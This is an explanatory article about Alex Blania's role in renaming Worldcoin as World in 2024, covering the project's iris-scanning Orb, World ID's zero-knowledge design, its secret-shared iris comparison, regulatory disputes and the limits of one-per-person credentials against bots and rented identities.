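# Alex Blania and the 2024 renaming of Worldcoin as World

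## Worldcoin before the rename, 2019 to October 2024

World, called Worldcoin until 17 October 2024, is a project that gives people a digital credential, World ID, showing that the holder is a real person who has enrolled only once. To get one, a person looks into the Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the face and irises. World ID is stored on the person's phone and lets them prove to an app that they are a verified human without giving a name. In many countries, new members also receive a cryptocurrency token, WLD. Alex Blania runs Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the Orb, and is the project's main public advocate. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is a co-founder and chairs Tools for Humanity.

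The project was about five years old when Blania and Altman dropped "coin" from its name. It had begun as a plan to give money to everyone on earth, but by then its founders described it mostly as a way to tell people from machines.

### Founders, company and foundation

Schwartz (2024) reports in *The crypto token for Sam Altman’s eyeball-scanning startup Worldcoin* that Altman founded Worldcoin in 2019 with the entrepreneur Max Novendstern and brought in Blania, then a physics student, in 2020. Blania had earned degrees in industrial engineering and physics at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg before studying physics at Caltech. In an October 2023 talk, whose transcript OpenAI published, he said he started on the technical side and later became chief executive. By the launch in July 2023, Novendstern had left for an AI-focused investment project, and Fortune (2023) called Blania the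 main player behind Worldcoin.

Tools for Humanity is a for-profit company with venture funding. In late 2023 it had about 200 staff, half of them in Germany. The Worldcoin Foundation, now the World Foundation, is a separate non-profit that dates from 2022 and acts as steward of the protocol. Its subsidiary World Assets Ltd. minted the WLD tokens, according to Converge Digest. In April 2024 the foundation announced plans for a blockchain called World Chain (Rowe, 2024, *Worldcoin, Sam Altman’s eye-scanning crypto project, announces its own blockchain*).

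The foundation and Tools for Humanity were less separate than Blania suggested when he told the OpenAI audience that the foundation held all the intellectual property and that he did not control it. Schwartz (2023), in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization*, found that two of the foundation's three directors had been early employees of Tools for Humanity and that the third was not named online. The company was also still the only maker of Orbs.

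### Why one person with many accounts is a problem

Proof of personhood is evidence that an online account belongs to a real person who holds only one such account. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described it more exactly in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (July 2023), as a system that keeps a list of public keys, each controlled by a different human. (A public key is the shareable half of a pair of numbers; only the holder of the private half can act in its name.) A person can add only one key to the list, and a bot can add none.

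Accounts cost almost nothing to create, so anything a service gives out per account, such as free trials, votes or payments, goes disproportionately to whoever creates the most accounts. Buterin worried that without proof of personhood, rich actors and hostile governments can capture online votes, while services that charge for entry to keep attackers out also exclude poorer users. Checking passports or credit cards solves the problem but sacrifices much of users' privacy, and governments can issue themselves as many fake identities as they like. Worldcoin needed a solution more urgently because it promised everyone an equal share of a coin, and those shares would soon end up with people who could pose as thousands.

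Other projects had tried to verify unique humans without special hardware. One, Idena, had members solve puzzles at the same moment so that nobody could take the test twice. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena did verify humans, but hidden pools of accounts soon formed, most of them controlled by "puppeteers" who at best paid the members for periodically proving their uniqueness. Any scheme of this kind is open to the same problem, because verifying a person at sign-up doesn't show who controls the account later.

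### One enrolment, step by step

According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of the project's white paper, enrolment begins on the phone, where World App creates two pairs of keys. Neither pair is derived from the person's eye. One pair controls an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet, and the other belongs to the World ID. The World ID's private key is a string of random bytes, and its public key is a hash of those bytes, a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly reverse.

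The person then goes to an Orb and holds up a QR code containing the World ID public key. Because the Orb reads the code by camera, it receives no information about the phone or its network. Its sensors and neural networks (seven of them, Blania said in 2023) check that a live human is present. It photographs both irises and converts the photos into an iris code, a string of bits. The photos stay on the device unless the person agrees to share them.

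Two photographs of one eye never give exactly the same code, so the system measures how far apart two codes are. The measure is the Hamming distance:

HD = (bits that disagree) / (bits compared)

*Quick Primer*, a Cambridge explainer, gives an example of two eight-bit codes that differ in four bits, for a score of 0.5. Codes from unrelated eyes match about as often as two series of coin tosses, so over many bits their score stays close to 0.5. A score well below that suggests that both codes came from the same eye.

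The Orb signs the iris code and the public key and sends both to a server, which compares the new code with every code already enrolled. This is much harder than unlocking a phone, where one face has to match one stored template. If two strangers' codes are too similar to tell apart with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, a system with N people enrolled wrongly rejects a newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about Np when Np is small. For a billion people, p must be far below one in a billion to keep wrongful rejections rare. Blania argued for irises on this basis, telling the OpenAI audience that faces and fingerprints do not carry enough information for this task. Tools for Humanity ran the comparison server itself, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. In May 2024 the project moved the codes to a multi-party computation system.

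If the iris code is new, the public key is added to a list on the Ethereum blockchain and the person has a World ID. The iris code does not go on the blockchain.

Later an app may ask for proof that its user is human. The phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold the private key to one of the public keys on the list", and the app cannot tell which one. That would still let someone vote twice, so the proof includes a further number, the nullifier:

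nullifier = hash(private key, context)

The context identifies the app and the action, such as a particular vote. If the same person tries again in the same context, the number is the same and the app rejects it. In another context the person gets a different number with no visible relation to the first, so two apps cannot match up their users.

The WLD grant works the same way. The phone sends a proof and a wallet address, and a program on the blockchain pays out if it has no record of that nullifier. Roberts (2023) reported in *What is Worldcoin?* that a token was worth a little over $2 at the launch.

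A cryptographer who reviewed the documentation and some of the code for *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023) expected to find a trap and mostly did not. The design kept the company from easily connecting a wallet to an iris record. However, Tools for Humanity stored each iris code with the matching public key, possibly alongside phone numbers and email addresses, and the white paper described using biometrics as a last resort for recovering lost accounts. Biometric data would then have given access to money, making it far riskier to store. The cryptographer had been certain that the whole project was an excuse to build a valuable biometric database, but was about 40% confident of this after the review and still would not get scanned.

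As with Idena, identities could be sold, because whoever holds the phone's keys controls the World ID. Fortune (2023) reported black-market sales within a week of the launch. Blania planned to address this with a face check on the phone, due in November 2023, but he conceded that attackers could bypass it with emulators. Buterin also warned that a single malicious or hacked Orb manufacturer could create unlimited fake people.

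### From a coin for everyone to telling humans from AI

The project became public in June 2021. Fortune (2021) described an idea built on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, and on global redistribution of wealth. Altman and Blania wanted as many people as possible to own cryptocurrency, and planned to use iris scans to protect the coin from fraud. The reaction was so negative that the project later used zero-knowledge proofs to break the link between scan and wallet, according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin unveils World ID protocol and SDK*.

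The company was already considering an identity business by April 2022, when BuzzFeed News quoted a confidential company presentation that called the technology "a new kind of CAPTCHA for Web3". A CAPTCHA is the puzzle that asks website visitors to show they are not robots. Blania told the same reporters that nobody had wanted to build a biometric device and that it was "just the only solution we found". The AI argument therefore partly predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, but ChatGPT made it much easier to persuade people. Altman told Bloomberg at the launch, in remarks carried by BNN Bloomberg, that there was more interest and understanding now that AI had become a bigger factor in the world.

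In their launch letter of 24 July 2023, *Introducing Worldcoin*, Blania and Altman (2023) hoped to increase economic opportunity, to distinguish humans from AI online while preserving privacy, and to enable global democratic processes. They listed "AI-funded UBI" last, as something to which the project might "eventually show a potential path". People would still receive the token "simply for being human". Blania put AI first in a separate statement that day, saying the need for proof of personhood was "no longer a topic of serious debate" (quoted in The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin launches token with more than two million sign-ups*).

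### Blania at the OpenAI Forum

Blania gave his fullest early account of the project in October 2023 at the OpenAI Forum, OpenAI's event series. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, interviewed him. The transcript shows that Blania still thought first in terms of wealth. He said the project had started from the premises that artificial general intelligence would arrive and its gains should reach everyone, and that decentralized finance could give billions of people more freedom if it ever reached scale.

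For the next two years, he expected demand for a "decentralized human gate" for online services. Global governance of AI systems would come next, then UBI, first as experiments. When an audience member pressed him on where the basic income would come from, he answered that Worldcoin was not solving UBI "in any way or shape". He said it could distribute the money if a company such as OpenAI decided to share revenue with everyone enrolled. That is a much smaller claim than the one attached to the coin in 2021.

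Blania argued for iris scans mainly by ruling out the alternatives. He said about 45% of the world's people had no government digital identity that could serve the purpose, and that governments might attack a system that became important enough. Networks in which members vouch for one another, he said, broke down as soon as money was at stake. Buterin favoured starting with biometrics and later moving to such networks. Blania agreed in principle but thought AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would build up false reputations too fast. That left biometrics, and he thought only the iris would work. His reasoning holds if the system must cover everyone on earth and admit each person only once. A website that only wants fewer bots can use a weaker check, but Blania said little about that case.

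An agent developer asked what would happen when people sent software to order their groceries. Blania replied that proof of personhood caps the number of agents one person can deploy and that the user would authorise the agent for each action. He did not think anyone knew yet how merchants would handle this. He also did not present AI as a menace, and said Twitter's bot problem did not come close to outweighing AI's benefits.

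Blania said the project had verified 2.3 million people with about 300 Orbs and aimed to have 50,000 of the devices. Each verification cost about $6. He called Worldcoin a "moonshot" with many ways to fail, and said decentralization and government policy were the hardest problems. His policy team had one person at the time.

### The troubles attached to the old name

In April 2022 BuzzFeed News reported that Worldcoin had stored almost half a million iris scans from its field tests, while the people scanned held vouchers for a token that did not exist yet. The project recruited through local contractors, who normally earned $3 per sign-up and lost their Orbs if they got fewer than 500 sign-ups a week for two weeks in a row. Two contractors said they could sign up the same person more than once. Blania admitted that this had happened, blamed some early prototypes, and said that communication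 and marketing "could have been clearer and better" in some places.

A day later Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi published an investigation in MIT Technology Review. According to Context's *What is Worldcoin and what does it mean for our privacy?*, they accused the company of "deceptive marketing practices" and of failing to get meaningful informed consent. Blania's defence that these were tests explains faulty Orbs better than it explains why people did not know what they had agreed to.

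Consent was also an issue in Kenya, which suspended enrolment in August 2023 over security, privacy and financial concerns. The project had kept collecting personal data after the country's data protection commissioner told it to stop. Quartz found fraudsters there paying new members about $7 in cash for tokens worth about $60. Blania went to Nairobi that September to defend the project before the National Assembly. In June 2024 the Kenyan police dropped their investigation, which allowed operations to resume.

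French and British regulators announced inquiries within days of the launch. On 6 March 2024 Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and processing personal data in the country and to block what it already held, for up to three months. AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) cited complaints about poor information, the scanning of minors and obstacles to withdrawing consent. The company asked a Madrid court to halt the order and lost. When the order ran out, the company made a legally binding commitment not to operate in Spain until the authority in Bavaria, where it has its engineering base in Erlangen, had reached a final decision, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024). Portugal's regulator temporarily banned data collection on 26 March 2024, on much the same grounds as Spain's.

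Hong Kong's privacy commissioner searched six of Worldcoin's premises under warrant in January 2024 and ruled on 22 May that the project's data collection had broken the territory's privacy law. South Korea's regulator also opened an investigation.

Schwartz reported in December 2023 that Americans could visit an Orb and get a World ID, but that the project withheld its token, WLD, from them because it feared the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. This was still the case in October 2024.

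## Blania's case on 17 October 2024

Blania and Altman renamed Worldcoin as World on 17 October 2024 at "A New World", their event in San Francisco. By then, the project had verified about seven million people.

### The new name and the four steps

In a statement carried by Silicon UK's *Worldcoin Rebrands To World Network, Ramps Up Iris Scanning*, the company said that as the project and World ID had grown, "the name 'Worldcoin' no longer encapsulates the mission of the project". It described that mission vaguely, as "to accelerate every human". Axios' *Altman's new World* (2024) gives a clearer explanation: World wanted to focus less on its cryptocurrency roots and more on letting people verify themselves in a world full of bots.

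The project kept its financial side. The WLD token kept the name Worldcoin, and the project's own blockchain, World Chain, launched the same day. In its press release, World Network (2024) still aimed to be the world's "largest, most inclusive identity and financial public utility".

On stage, the founders presented World ID as an anonymous human layer for the internet, according to *Worldcoin*, The Tape Drive's newsletter account of the keynote. A layer here is a service that many apps share. Blania acknowledged that the Orb makes people uneasy, but said the project never stores a complete iris scan and splits the data so that no single organisation controls it.

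Blania also presented the plan "to build a human network", which Coinlive's *A New Chapter for Worldcoin* (2024) credits to him. It had four steps:

1. Build an anonymous proof of personhood.
2. Distribute ownership of the network by giving verified people WLD.
3. Scale and decentralize, with more Orbs and more partners.
4. Use the network to make the benefits of AI accessible to everyone.

According to Coinlive, the project had completed its first two phases by developing the Orb and building a blockchain-based network. That is fair for the Orb, but it is hard to call the distribution of ownership finished. The project had built a way to distribute ownership, but seven million people are fewer than one in a thousand of the world's population, and Americans still could not receive the token.

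The current task was therefore to scale. "We aim for far more," Blania said of the seven million, and ID Tech's *Rebranded Worldcoin Leans Into Biometric ID, Deepfake Detection* (2024) gives the goal as a billion verified users. In October 2021 the project had already promised a billion users by the end of 2023, a target it missed by 99.4%, according to Protos' *Worldcoin rebrands to World after missing eyeball target by 99.4%*. Altman's figure on 17 October 2024, 15 million, was larger than Blania's because it included World App users who had not been scanned by an Orb.

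Blania had reported 2.3 million verified people in October 2023, so the project had added about 4.7 million in a year. At that pace, reaching a billion would take more than two centuries. If the total kept tripling every year, as it roughly had, it would take about four and a half years. The plan only makes sense at the faster rate, which would require far more Orbs.

### Bots and deepfakes came before agents

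AI agents had a small part in the 2024 event, though they later became central to World's pitch. The press release contains nothing about them. It presents Deep Face, which checks that the person on a video call holds a given World ID, as a defence against online fraud. The company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024) includes the question "How will humans & AI coexist?", but the specific danger it describes is deepfakes. Blania's interview with Axios was about deepfakes and bots.

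The Tape Drive reports that Altman used the word "agents" on stage for the machines that people would need to be told apart from. Blania had discussed agents at length at the OpenAI Forum a year before, but he did not build his public case on them in October 2024. By 2025 the emphasis had moved to agents. MLex reported that Altman told a conference of privacy professionals that agents called for a new approach to privacy and safety, and offered World as one solution.

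Altman also tied the project less closely to AI than Blania did. He said at the event that people would need to authenticate their personhood for many reasons, "of which AI and our version of AI are only one".

### What Blania told reporters

Blania told Axios that governments had at first asked what the project was doing and said that nobody needed such data, but that this had "really changed quite drastically" in the last year. He said governments now invited World into discussions, and some, including Taiwan and Malaysia, had become partners in digital identity verification. He expected "many, many more like this".

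This was true of only some governments. World was still shut out of Spain and Portugal and under review in Argentina and Britain, according to Protos, and South Korea's privacy regulator had fined the foundation and Tools for Humanity 1.1 billion won. Blania could still be right about the change. The ministries that want digital identity schemes usually don't enforce privacy law, so a partnership with them doesn't protect World from the agencies that do.

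Blania modelled World's business on large consumer networks. Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Blania*, a compilation of his public statements, quotes an interview with The Block in which he compared World with PayPal and Facebook. He said such networks "only become useful once they are at scale", so for now the company cared only about distribution and the number of verified users. According to Axios, World meant to establish itself as the best answer to the identity problem and then find ways to make money. By May 2025 the intended source was fees. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-05-06* (2025), the record of a meeting at the web standards body, describes a token that gets the network started and a fee system that later sustains it.

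### Five premises

Put together, Blania's statements make an argument with five premises:

1. AI will pass for human online.
2. The checks that websites use now will fail.
3. The remedy is a credential that each human can get only once.
4. Such a credential needs biometrics.
5. World should supply it.

They are not equally strong. A reader can accept the first three and still have no reason to visit an Orb.

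The evidence that AI can pass for human became strong within months of the event. *The Turing Line Has Been Crossed*, a newsletter article, describes an experiment at UC San Diego in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, fooled them 73% of the time when researchers told it to play a particular type of person, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Passing for human over months of posting is harder, but Blania expected AI to manage it too. He told Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that automated accounts would build a reputation over time until nobody could tell what was real.

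Steven Adler (then at OpenAI), Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues had made a similar case in the August 2024 paper *Personhood credentials*. The paper identifies two trends: AI is getting harder to distinguish from people and cheaper to run in large numbers. The second matters at least as much, because a hundred thousand convincing fake accounts, unlike a single one, can swing a poll or drown out a discussion.

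TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania on Worldcoin's US launch* (2025) summarises Blania's view that online reputation, government ID and phone cameras all fall short, either because AI can spoof them or because they are not global, anonymous and private. Only the first reason is a prediction about AI, such as that a phone camera will accept a generated face. The second can apply even to checks that work against bots. A passport system that reveals a user's name may still keep bots out, and falls short only if the user should stay anonymous. Adler and colleagues made the same distinction. They thought that sophisticated AI could beat CAPTCHAs, while strict identity checks revealed too much about users for many purposes.

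World's own decisions showed that whether a passport is good enough depends on the purpose. At the event, it introduced a way to join with a passport and no Orb scan. Nelson (2024), in *Sam Altman's Eye-Scanning Orbs Can Now be Summoned 'Like a Pizza'*, quotes its security chief, Adrian Ludwig, on the limits of that route: "we just know they're a thing that has a passport". Yet the World Foundation decided to let people with verified passports claim WLD, where it was available, before an Orb scan.

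### What a one-per-person credential can fix

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. The issuer must give each person at most one, and nobody must be able to trace the holder's activity or link it across services, even if the services and the issuer compare records. World ID aims to meet both requirements, which is why it uses a different nullifier in each context.

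Such a credential is good for counting people, and it makes cheating more expensive. Blania says in TBPN Digest's *Alex Blania* (2026) that a bot farm becomes far more expensive because it has to hire real people and can no longer grow on its own.

World ID does much less about deepfakes, the other danger Blania stressed in 2024, than about bots. Dealing with bots requires a way to count people without knowing who they are, but the victim of a fake video call needs to know whether the caller is really her boss. An anonymous credential cannot show that, because the fraudster may be a verified human with a valid World ID of his own. World therefore needed an extra tool, Deep Face, which ties a particular face to a particular credential.

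World ID's effectiveness against bots also depends on how many people have it. A social network that required it in October 2024 would have locked out nearly all its users. A network that made it optional could put a badge on verified accounts, but bots would still operate among the unverified ones. Blania conceded this in his remark about PayPal and scale.

### A rented World ID

Suppose a forum allows one account per verified person. Ana has visited an Orb and holds a World ID. A marketing firm offers her $10 a month to use her ID.

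The firm opens the forum's sign-up page and asks Ana for a proof. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof and her nullifier for the forum. The proof is valid and the nullifier is new, so the forum opens an account. The firm connects the account to a language model, which posts all day.

If Ana later wants an account for herself, her phone will produce the same nullifier and the forum will refuse it, because she has already rented out her only account. The firm can't get a second account from her either, so to get 10,000 accounts it must find 10,000 people like Ana, at a cost of $100,000 a month. Before the forum enforced a limit of one account per person, the firm might have created them for almost nothing.

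The forum's operators still have no evidence that a human is writing. They don't know whether Ana has read the posts, agrees with them or remembers that the account exists. They also can't tell that one firm controls 10,000 of the forum's members, because the privacy that keeps services from tracking Ana also hides the firm. A face check on her phone would not help much, since Ana is paid to cooperate and can look into the camera whenever the firm asks. Idena's puppeteers exploited the same weakness. Adler and colleagues discussed expiry dates and repeated authentication as ways to limit the damage from transferred credentials. Both raise the cost of renting, but a willing seller can comply with them.

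The polling app that World showed at the event is a harder case than the forum. World promised that every respondent would be a different human. If people rented out their credentials, one buyer could choose all the answers even though each response came from a different person's World ID.

Now suppose Ana keeps her World ID and lets an AI agent use it to buy concert tickets, which the seller limits to two per person. The agent presents the same kind of proof, which shows the seller that the purchase is tied to one enrolled person. That is enough to enforce the limit, even though software bought the tickets. On a dating app, it would matter a great deal whether a user was dealing with software.

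According to Buteau, Blania later distinguished three cases: a human, an agent acting with a human's authority, and an independent agent. A plain World ID proof can exclude an independent agent that has no access to anyone's credential, but it cannot distinguish Ana from software she has authorised. World later released a toolkit for delegating a World ID openly, described in The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The toolkit lets an honest agent identify itself as an agent, but the marketing firm has no reason to use it.

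### Irises, and World as the issuer

Adler and colleagues did not think that a personhood credential had to be biometric. Governments or other trusted institutions could issue it, and it could be local or global. Blania's objections to government ID, as Buteau reports them, concern free speech, anonymity and coverage across borders. Coverage is the most serious objection for a global network. The cryptography that World uses can partly answer the other two, because it lets a person prove they hold a state-issued credential without revealing which one, although the state still decides who gets it.

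Several issuers would loosen the limit, because a person could collect a credential from each. A forum that accepted five issuers might end up with five accounts per person. That would still stop a bot farm whose single operator needs 10,000 accounts. It would be useless for a close vote or for handing out equal shares of a coin, where claiming five shares would be a serious theft. The project needs a single worldwide check, and therefore iris scans, mostly because of its plans for money and global voting. Blania based his public case in 2024 on the bot problem, which can be addressed with a much less strict check.

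Buterin had been more favourable to biometrics in his July 2023 essay, but he grouped the risks of World's approach under privacy, accessibility, centralization and security. An iris record might leak information. People far from an Orb cannot enrol. Outsiders cannot confirm that an Orb has no back door, and attackers might steal keys from people's phones, coerce people at the scan or fool the device with artificial eyes. He thought no form of proof of personhood was ideal and hoped that different kinds would coexist.

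World had replies to each. It promised more Orbs in more places, and the new model had a removable memory card for auditing and would run open-source code. In November 2024 the World Foundation's head of blockchain discussed the essay at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. *Exploring Proof of Personhood* (Bloemen, 2024) proposed protecting privacy with zero-knowledge proofs and computation split among several parties. These are serious answers to the privacy risk, but they still require trust in the Orb, because a rigged device could submit invented iris codes and the later cryptography would process them as if they were real. An auditor can read the memory card to learn what software one Orb runs, but this doesn't establish that every Orb can be trusted.

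Blania's answer to why World in particular should issue the credential was that the protocol must outgrow its founding company and become public infrastructure, as Ethereum did, with many independent organisations building on it. The press release described Tools for Humanity as "governed entirely independently" of the World Foundation, though Schwartz's findings about the foundation's directors made that hard to accept. Blania's plan treated scaling and decentralizing as a single step, but a company can scale without decentralizing, and everyone who enrols before it decentralizes has to trust the company.

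## What was announced, how it works and what was delivered

On 17 October 2024, Blania and Altman presented, among other things, a blockchain, a new system for comparing irises and a check for video calls. The blockchain went live that day, and the iris system followed in 2025. The video-call check became generally available to Zoom's corporate customers only in October 2026.

### The new Orb

The redesigned Orb has a chip from Nvidia's Jetson line, which runs neural networks on the device. World Network promised nearly five times the AI performance of the old model and 30% fewer parts. The extra speed matters because the Orb itself checks that a live human is present, and fewer parts make it easier to build in large numbers. World also wanted to bring Orbs closer to people through flagship locations, self-service kiosks and home delivery by Rappi, a Latin American delivery app.

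Reports of the keynote differ on how many Orbs it would take to reach a billion people. Rich Heley, the device chief at Tools for Humanity, asked for about a thousand more Orbs in some reports and a thousand times as many in others. Blania had reported about 300 Orbs a year earlier, so the total would be either 1,300 or 300,000. The smaller number doesn't fit the plan. If 300 Orbs did all the previous year's enrollments, each enrolled about 15,700 people, and at that rate 1,300 Orbs would need nearly 50 years to reach a billion. Blania's target in 2023 had been 50,000 Orbs.

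By October 2026, World was also offering to set up an Orb in an employer's office so that any employee could enrol, according to a sales document quoted in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026).

The company said that the new Orb's removable SD card gave "full auditability". An inspector can take out the card and compare its software with the code World has published. This would expose a crude fraud, such as a program that secretly keeps the photographs, but not a malicious chip or instructions stored elsewhere. The inspector also cannot tell whether the same card was in the Orb last week, because anyone who can remove the card can swap it.

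### How to compare two irises

World's announcement also included AMPC, a system that compares iris codes without letting any one party read them. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Some of the researchers worked for the Worldcoin Foundation and others for TACEO, an Austrian cryptography company that the foundation partly funded.

Each iris code has 12,800 bits. A mask of the same length marks the bits to ignore because an eyelash or eyelid covered that part of the iris. The fractional Hamming distance between two codes is the share of bits that differ, among those that neither mask excludes.

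Two codes match if their distance is below a threshold t. Ha, Hanrot and colleagues (2026) explain in *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* that raising t turns away more honest newcomers, while lowering it lets more people enrol twice. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* (2023), which reports about 1.36 million comparisons between irises in a West African database, concludes that a distance below about 0.3 is extremely unlikely for two different eyes. World's threshold may differ, but 0.3 can serve as an example.

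For example, if eyelashes hide two bits in a pair of ten-bit codes, eight bits are usable. If two of those eight disagree, the distance is 2/8 = 0.25 and the codes match.

A tilted head complicates this by shifting the whole pattern. An eye can also rotate by almost 15 degrees either way, according to *Quick Primer*. World's system therefore tries each new code in 31 slightly different rotations and looks for a match in any of them. It does this for both eyes, making 62 comparisons for every person already enrolled.

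The system also needs a rule for combining the results from the two eyes. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, part of its copy of the white paper, gives a false match rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for one leading algorithm and says that World's algorithm performed about as well. With seven million people enrolled, an honest newcomer would have about a 79% chance of being rejected if a match on either eye were enough for rejection. If both eyes must match, and errors on the two eyes are independent, the chance falls below one in ten million. However, a person trying to enrol twice then gets through if either eye fails to match, which happens about once in 3,600 attempts at the same algorithm's error rate. The white paper concludes that the project must require both eyes to match to enrol billions.

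### Secret sharing with small numbers

To compare codes in secret, Bloemen and colleagues first turn the distance into a sum. A usable 0 becomes +1, a usable 1 becomes −1, and a hidden bit becomes 0. Multiplying two codes position by position then gives +1 wherever they agree, −1 wherever they disagree and 0 wherever either bit is hidden. The codes match if

sum of products > (1 − 2t) × (usable bits)

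In the ten-bit example, six agreements and two disagreements give a sum of 4. With t = 0.3, the sum has to exceed 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the codes match, as before.

The next step is to hide the numbers. Suppose the Orb has to store +1 with three parties. It picks a random number, say 4, and gives party 1 the value 1 + 4, party 2 the value 1 + 2 × 4 and party 3 the value 1 + 3 × 4. In this example each party keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so the shares are 5, 9 and 2. Party 1 can't learn anything from its 5, because every possible secret fits some choice of random number. If parties 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can work out the secret. The shares differ by 4, so the random number was 4 and the secret was 5 − 4 = 1.

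Now a newcomer arrives whose bit in this position is −1, which is the same as 10 when only remainders count. The Orb hides it with the random number 3. Each party multiplies its two shares:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the enrolled bit (+1) | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Share of the newcomer's bit (−1) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Product (remainder after dividing by 11) | 10 | 1 | 5 |

A fixed formula recovers the true product from the three results: 3 × 10 − 3 × 1 + 5 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, equivalent to −1. The bits therefore differ, and nobody had to reveal either one to find this out.

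The real system works with remainders after division by 65,536, and the parties never recover individual products. Each party adds up its own results for the whole code before it sends anything. For a database of a million codes, this cuts the data the parties must send to calculate the distances from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The parties then compare the hidden sum with the threshold, again using shares, and reveal only whether there was a match.

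In May 2024, the Worldcoin Foundation launched a multi-party system and announced the deletion of the old iris codes. That system left the distances and masks readable. AMPC, which later replaced it, hides both, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC*.

### One newcomer against seven million people

In their 2024 benchmark, Bloemen and colleagues gave each of the three parties eight Nvidia H100 chips and reached 4.29 billion iris-code comparisons a second. Checking both of a newcomer's eyes against seven million people, at 31 rotations per eye, takes 62 × 7 million = 434 million comparisons, or about 0.1 seconds at that rate. The benchmark handled newcomers in batches of 32, so each would wait about three seconds for the batch to finish.

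For the 2025 launch, World gave a much lower figure of 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" a second. The check takes 7/50 = 0.14 seconds if each comparison is between two people, including both eyes and all rotations, or 8.7 seconds if each is between two single codes.

The first reading is almost certainly right. At 8.7 seconds per person, the system could check fewer than 10,000 people a day, while the project had enrolled nearly 13,000 a day in the year before the rename. Dividing the 2024 speed by 62 also gives about 69 million people a second, which is fairly close to 50 million.

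Checking a newcomer takes more work as more people enroll. At the 2024 speed, checking one person against a billion others would take about 14 seconds, and hundreds of thousands more people would need checking the same day. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale* describes the planned solution, which searches a network of similar codes instead of comparing the newcomer with everyone. Inversed Tech built this search for World and was still rolling it out when it published that account.

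### Who holds the shares

The secrecy depends on the parties not pooling their shares. Any two of the three can reconstruct every iris code, as Ha and colleagues point out, so it matters a great deal who the parties are.

In November 2024 the operators were not very independent. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) found no serious bugs in the code but objected to the planned set-up. Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity, which were closely connected, were to run one node each, and together they could have read everything. The third operator had yet to be chosen. All three nodes were on Amazon's cloud service. The protocol also assumed that every node would follow the rules, and the auditors warned that a single malicious node could compromise it. The report also notes that the software omitted a step, described in the paper, that merges all the answers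 into one to hide which enrolled code matched.

Before the launch, World fixed the most obvious problem by moving the nodes to outside operators. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists the new operators as Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and three universities: Erlangen-Nuremberg (where Blania studied), KAIST in South Korea and UC Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node any more. This is an improvement because World can no longer read the codes by combining its own shares.

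The system still depended on Amazon. Crowdfund Insider describes each node as an AWS machine, and Ha and colleagues argue that the method's need for fast connections pushes the parties into the same physical location. They propose a different form of encryption that allows more parties and needs much less communication. World was developing protected hardware to make it harder for an operator to tamper with its own node.

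Least Authority had already reviewed a two-node version in April 2024, before it was in use. A third audit, Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025), covered code meant to prove that shares are computed correctly. It found that a missing check on the slope, the random number in the example above, would have let someone sign up more than once. Hiding the codes makes such mistakes harder to catch, because nobody can look at the data and notice an error.

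### A passport check

World ID Credentials lets people prove facts from their passports without an Orb scan. A modern passport contains a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the issuing state. The holder taps the passport against a phone, which reads the chip and stores the data.

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a customer is over 18. The customer's phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that the customer holds data signed by a state, with a birth date more than 18 years ago. The shop checks the proof and learns that the customer is over 18, but not the customer's name, birth date or passport number. World Network said that people could prove nationality or ownership of a passport in the same way.

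Reading a passport's chip works well for age checks, where it doesn't matter if the same person passes twice. It is weaker as proof of personhood, because someone with two nationalities can have two passports. It also doesn't show that the person holding the phone is the one named in the passport, which would require a separate face comparison.

World later offered the underlying tools to other developers. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes software released that September to simplify zero-knowledge proofs on phones for uses including age checks and digital identity.

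### Deep Face, from the keynote to Zoom

World announced Deep Face, its check for video calls. World had no agreement with Apple, Meta or Zoom in 2024, although some reports on the announcement mentioned partnerships with them.

The Zoom agreement came 18 months later. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported it on 17 April 2026, along with new or expanded integrations at DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify. Zoom said the integration was meant for uses such as financial approvals and health consultations. After a beta programme, World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October 2026, and Blania presented it at Money20/20, a financial technology conference. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that it was part of a wider set of products for banks,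 which also included verification for AI agents.

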